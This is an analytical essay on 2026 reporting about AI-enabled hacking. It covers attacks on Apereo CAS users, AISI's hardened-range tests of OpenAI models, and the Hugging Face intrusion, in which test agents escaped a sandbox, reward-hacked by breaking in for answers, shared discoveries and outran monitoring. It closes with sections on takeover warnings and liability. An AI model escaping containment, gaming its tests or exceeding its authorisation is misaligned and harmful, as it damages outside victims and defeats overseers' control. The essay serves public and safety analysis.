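Johnson's clearest example of how little an attacker may have to contribute comes from a conference talk by Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst. Someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in. The instructions were rudimentary and did not explain how to study the target or what to look for. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a familiar type of vulnerability. This looks like AI helping someone with little skill, though an expert in a hurry might have typed the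 same instructions. Loui said that the attackers CrowdStrike tracks often use older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

The Apereo attacker was more involved. Johnson reported that between 4 and 9 October one operator broke into an American logistics company, an American insurer and a multinational insurer. All three used Apereo's login software, which lets employees reach many systems with one password, and the attacker probably got in through the same flaw each time. In a single 74-minute session during the third attack, the attacker decrypted login details, moved into the system that manages the company's accounts and copied passwords and certificate keys. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike warns of AI-assisted attacks on Apereo CAS* that the attacker worked out the company's own encryption in about six minutes.

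The model's work in those six minutes is slightly at odds with Meyers' remark that AI is mostly doing what we already know. Taking apart an unfamiliar program is an old technique, but the model could not have learned the answer from public material if the encryption was private to the company. A person could have done the same work, probably much more slowly, though CrowdStrike offered no comparison.

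The attacks became faster and more complex from the first to the third, which CrowdStrike credited to the operator's adjustments between bursts of activity. Some improvement was to be expected anyway, as all three victims ran the same software. Still, AISI's tests suggest that the operator's involvement helped. GLM-5.2, working alone on The Last Ones, stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, while the Apereo attacker, who was probably using a customised GLM model, got what they wanted from three real companies. The comparison is rough because the targets differed and the attacker may have improved the model.

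### Original research on a test network

A week after the NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. The result suggests that AI-enabled attacks will not always be limited to familiar methods.

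Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gave the fullest account of the test. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for offices, administrators and researchers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details, a harder start than Cato gave its agent. AISI told the models only that they had to gain control of the research systems. To do so, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques.

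Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours must refer to an unusually fast run, because the median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

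The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that isolates sensitive login data was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked any security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards.
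- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences.

The last item matters most for the claim that the models beat a hardened network, because they could skip part of the hardening. It is less of a reason to discount the research they did once they reached the protected systems. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also show that the network was not easy, even with these advantages.

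The gap between the models weakens Johnson's advice to forget the model. Against the same network, one OpenAI model always failed and its successors always succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump in other tests, some of which involved finding zero-days in real software and hardware. On problems that Irregular rated hard, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. A good harness may make an older model dangerous to a neglected network, but the choice of model seems to matter a great deal against a well-built network.

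The NCSC responded to the AISI result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is compatible with its calmer post of the week before, because the November post described what attackers had done, often with cheap models, and the December response described what the best models could do in a laboratory with their safeguards off. The November evidence is also biased, since victims are most likely to notice and report noisy attacks that use familiar methods. The absence of new techniques from their reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is using any.

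How long the two situations remain different depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with frontier models. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the July gap holds, attackers will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, which leaves defenders what AISI called "a short window to prepare". AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that frontier models had made since April.

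## Intrusions by models under test and the dispute over catastrophe

In the real attacks described so far, a person chose the victims. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the code-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. Johnson covered the break-in on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

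OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to look for them. CyberScoop reported that they used stolen login details and previously unknown flaws, so the intrusion was more inventive than most of the criminal attacks Johnson has covered.

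OpenAI later published a technical report with a fuller timeline. Agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that others had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator control of part of the system and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents in separate test runs shared their discoveries. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that its models were probably responsible.

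OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages and found ways onto the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this. The first agent to try was working on a spreadsheet, so the behaviour was not confined to hacking tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, so it shut the service down and made some fixes. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

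Johnson wrote in his first-day article that the attack "was carried out using OpenAI's ChatGPT". ChatGPT is the product the public uses, so a reader could easily conclude that somebody had used the ordinary chatbot to attack Hugging Face. But the OpenAI statement he quoted in the same article named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". In the technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the pre-release model, which it now described as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Johnson could not have known that on the first day, but the statement he had was enough to rule out "ChatGPT".

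OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but OpenAI said this afterwards, and its own monitoring had failed.

The intrusion differs from misuse because there was no malicious user. OpenAI's instructions did call for "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", but the company wanted the models to attack the exercise. The agents picked Hugging Face themselves, as a way to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Anthropic responded to the 2025 Claude campaign by banning accounts, but that would not stop this kind of intrusion. The developer has to train models to stay within the task, or contain and monitor them well enough to prevent harm when they stray. OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended", which is fair to say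 of the target, but the company had chosen to remove the safeguards.

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards on commercial models blocked its forensic work when it tried to investigate, while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Victims, like security testers, make requests that resemble an attacker's, so a strict filter will block some of their requests too. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to more capable models. This helps organisations that already have approval when an attack comes, but Hugging Face was added only afterwards.

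### Incidents at other companies

By early August, Johnson was reporting more "unsanctioned" hacks during tests. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing, and that the company had reviewed whether models could reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Johnson also listed Meta among the companies whose agents had hacked their way onto the open internet.

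*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, lists four incidents for Anthropic and adds that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked other companies. It also describes OpenAI agents hijacking a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed neither case until outside researchers had found it, so the public count of such incidents is probably too low.

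These incidents make it hard to blame one careless company. Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tests models' hacking abilities, discussed the leading laboratories' "grad student lab" security culture with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, but he has inside knowledge of the laboratories.

### The warnings

Two people at Anthropic turned the summer's incidents into a public argument about catastrophe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He had come there from OpenAI, according to *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (Kitson, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted his warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon also told CBS News that humans could not "unplug"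 a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

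Amodei's prediction applies to a swarm much more capable than the July agents and just as willing to ignore limits, and he proposed a plan to prevent it. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

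Amodei also wrote that the targets were "unrelated to the task at hand". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which the agents went to Hugging Face because it might have the answers. An agent that cheats to finish its task is dangerous, but it is easier to predict than one that attacks targets unrelated to its task.

Gizmodo was suspicious of the companies' motives, arguing that the hacks had been good publicity for OpenAI and Anthropic because they showed how powerful their models were, and that calling for a slowdown let the companies look like champions of safety without doing much. Outsiders can at least check the commitment to outside evaluators.

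### Johnson's critics of the apocalypse

Johnson's article of 17 September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collects objections from security professionals. Some argue that a particular disaster is implausible, and others that the danger is manageable. A manageable danger can still do a lot of harm if companies don't use the controls they have.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice president at the security company SentinelOne, took the hacks seriously but objected to what people inferred from them. He told Johnson that "doomer" arguments go from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything to AI killing everyone, and that the steps "just don't add up". He is right that each step needs its own argument. Someone can break into a company's computers without understanding the machinery they run, as whoever wrote ZionSiphon found with Israeli water plants. But the botnet Amodei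 warned about could do enormous economic damage without controlling everything or killing anyone, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to his warning. It applies better to people who treat the summer's hacks as proof that extinction is near.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied to Coxon that there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves out and running in the wild. The most capable models need specialised machines that "are functionally supercomputers", he wrote, and these exist essentially only in data centres. This is the most concrete argument in the article, and it makes Coxon's picture of a model spreading over thousands of ordinary computers very hard to believe. But "zero" is too strong, since there are many data centres and a model that can hack might get into one. Smaller models also need less hardware, and open-weight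 models are only months behind the frontier.

The Hugging Face agents did not need to copy themselves elsewhere, because they could attack another company while running on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time, but it did not notice the intrusion until six days after it ended. Tait's argument shows that developers can probably switch off their largest models, but this is reassuring only if they discover in time that they need to.

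Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said that Amodei's botnet prediction "is not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. Amodei gave the scenario only one sentence. Nobody can estimate how likely the scenario is without a mechanism, and a company asking for changes to a whole industry ought to provide one. But the omission doesn't show that the scenario is impossible, and publishing some details might be unwise.

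Two weeks earlier, Ciaran Martin (2026) had mocked the industry's alarm in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt). He noted that OpenAI led more than a hundred companies in a call for collective cyber defence the same week it published another report on its own agents' unauthorised hacking. He also complained that the independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had no input from anyone with cyber security experience. METR's researchers may not have needed much of that experience to judge why the agents behaved as they did, but they would need it to judge whether such agents could keep control of millions of hijacked computers while people tried to force them out.

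In the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) put the prediction to other security specialists, and they disagreed. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said swarms could cause many billions of dollars of damage today because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. That is a plausible way to reach Amodei's damage figure, but not to control the entire internet. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered such control nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies.

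Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute raised the question of cost. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while a swarm of agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. A commercial provider can cut the agents off, and attackers who use open-weight models still have to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This constraint is stronger if the attack needs the agents throughout. If the agents break in and then leave ordinary malware behind, the botnet could keep running after someone shuts the agents off.

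Matt Hartman, the former CISA official, made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He said that companies can monitor agents, restrict what they may do, detect unusual behaviour and build in stronger safeguards, though this would sacrifice some capability and speed. OpenAI's experience supports his claim. Its monitoring raised an alarm in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also expected its new controls to slow its research, which is one of the trade-offs Hartman described. But people let the test continue after the alarm, which counts against any suggestion that companies were already using these controls properly.

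Johnson isn't neutral about his interviewees' case against the "doomers". He writes that most of the public's concerns "are either technically impossible or can largely be controlled" without attributing the claim in that sentence, although the previous sentence introduces the view as that of a growing number of professionals. He says that Tait "pointed out" the hardware problem, which implies Tait is correct, and he calls the absence of federal oversight "glaring". Coxon's views come from his television interview and Amodei's from his essay. Johnson follows Coxon's claim with Tait's rebuttal, then turns to Hartman without including a reply from Coxon.

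Amodei would probably accept the headline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Hartman could have said the same. They disagree about whether familiar security measures are enough at the present speed of development, or whether the companies also have to slow down. Tait's and Guerrero-Saade's objections do little to settle that. The summer's events support Amodei on one point, because OpenAI fixed a known problem, restarted its tests and lost control of them again within a day. They do not support his timetable, which ends between March and September 2027.

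### Who is liable

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In October, Johnson reported on a debate over whether to hold AI companies responsible under that law, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, or with new legislation. He wrote that experts and policymakers wanted the companies to face consequences, but that existing law might offer no clear-cut answer.

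The hacking law is difficult to apply because the Act's central offences require somebody to access a computer intentionally without permission. Sokhansanj (2026) explained in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the law assumes a human meant to break in, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. A federal appeals court had by then ruled on a related question. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarised the ruling as saying that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but the person using it might. This leaves open what that person must have known or wanted. Legal experts told the Associated Press that any criminal case would face an extremely high burden.

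Civil claims look more promising because they can be based on carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because American courts have traditionally held keepers of wild animals liable even when they took care. Nelson's own argument depends on what the company knew, and OpenAI's alarms in May and June would weaken its defense. Each further incident also makes it harder for any developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the next.

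But somebody has to sue, and *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face has chosen not to. Regulators have limited powers too. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only "critical safety incidents", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. New legislation could lower that threshold without settling the harder question of intent. Regulators would then get the early warnings that OpenAI's staff had but did not act on.

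### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding vulnerabilities and developing fixes. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, Johnson (2026) placed the announcement in the context of "a summer of sandbox escaping hacks" and reported that OpenAI said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent and less prone to reward hacking.

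Caution about users' intent would help against a spy posing as a security tester, as the hackers in the Claude campaign did. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, where the users were OpenAI's own researchers and meant well. For that kind of incident, what matters is the training against reward hacking and the claim in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* that the model stays "within the scope that researchers set". A convincing test of that claim would give the model a task it could complete only by breaking the rules, and check whether it stopped instead.

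OpenAI relied on restricted access as well as training. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get the model at first, because of fears that it could make attacks far more powerful in the wrong hands. Defenders without approval when an attack begins will have to use other models, as Hugging Face did in July.
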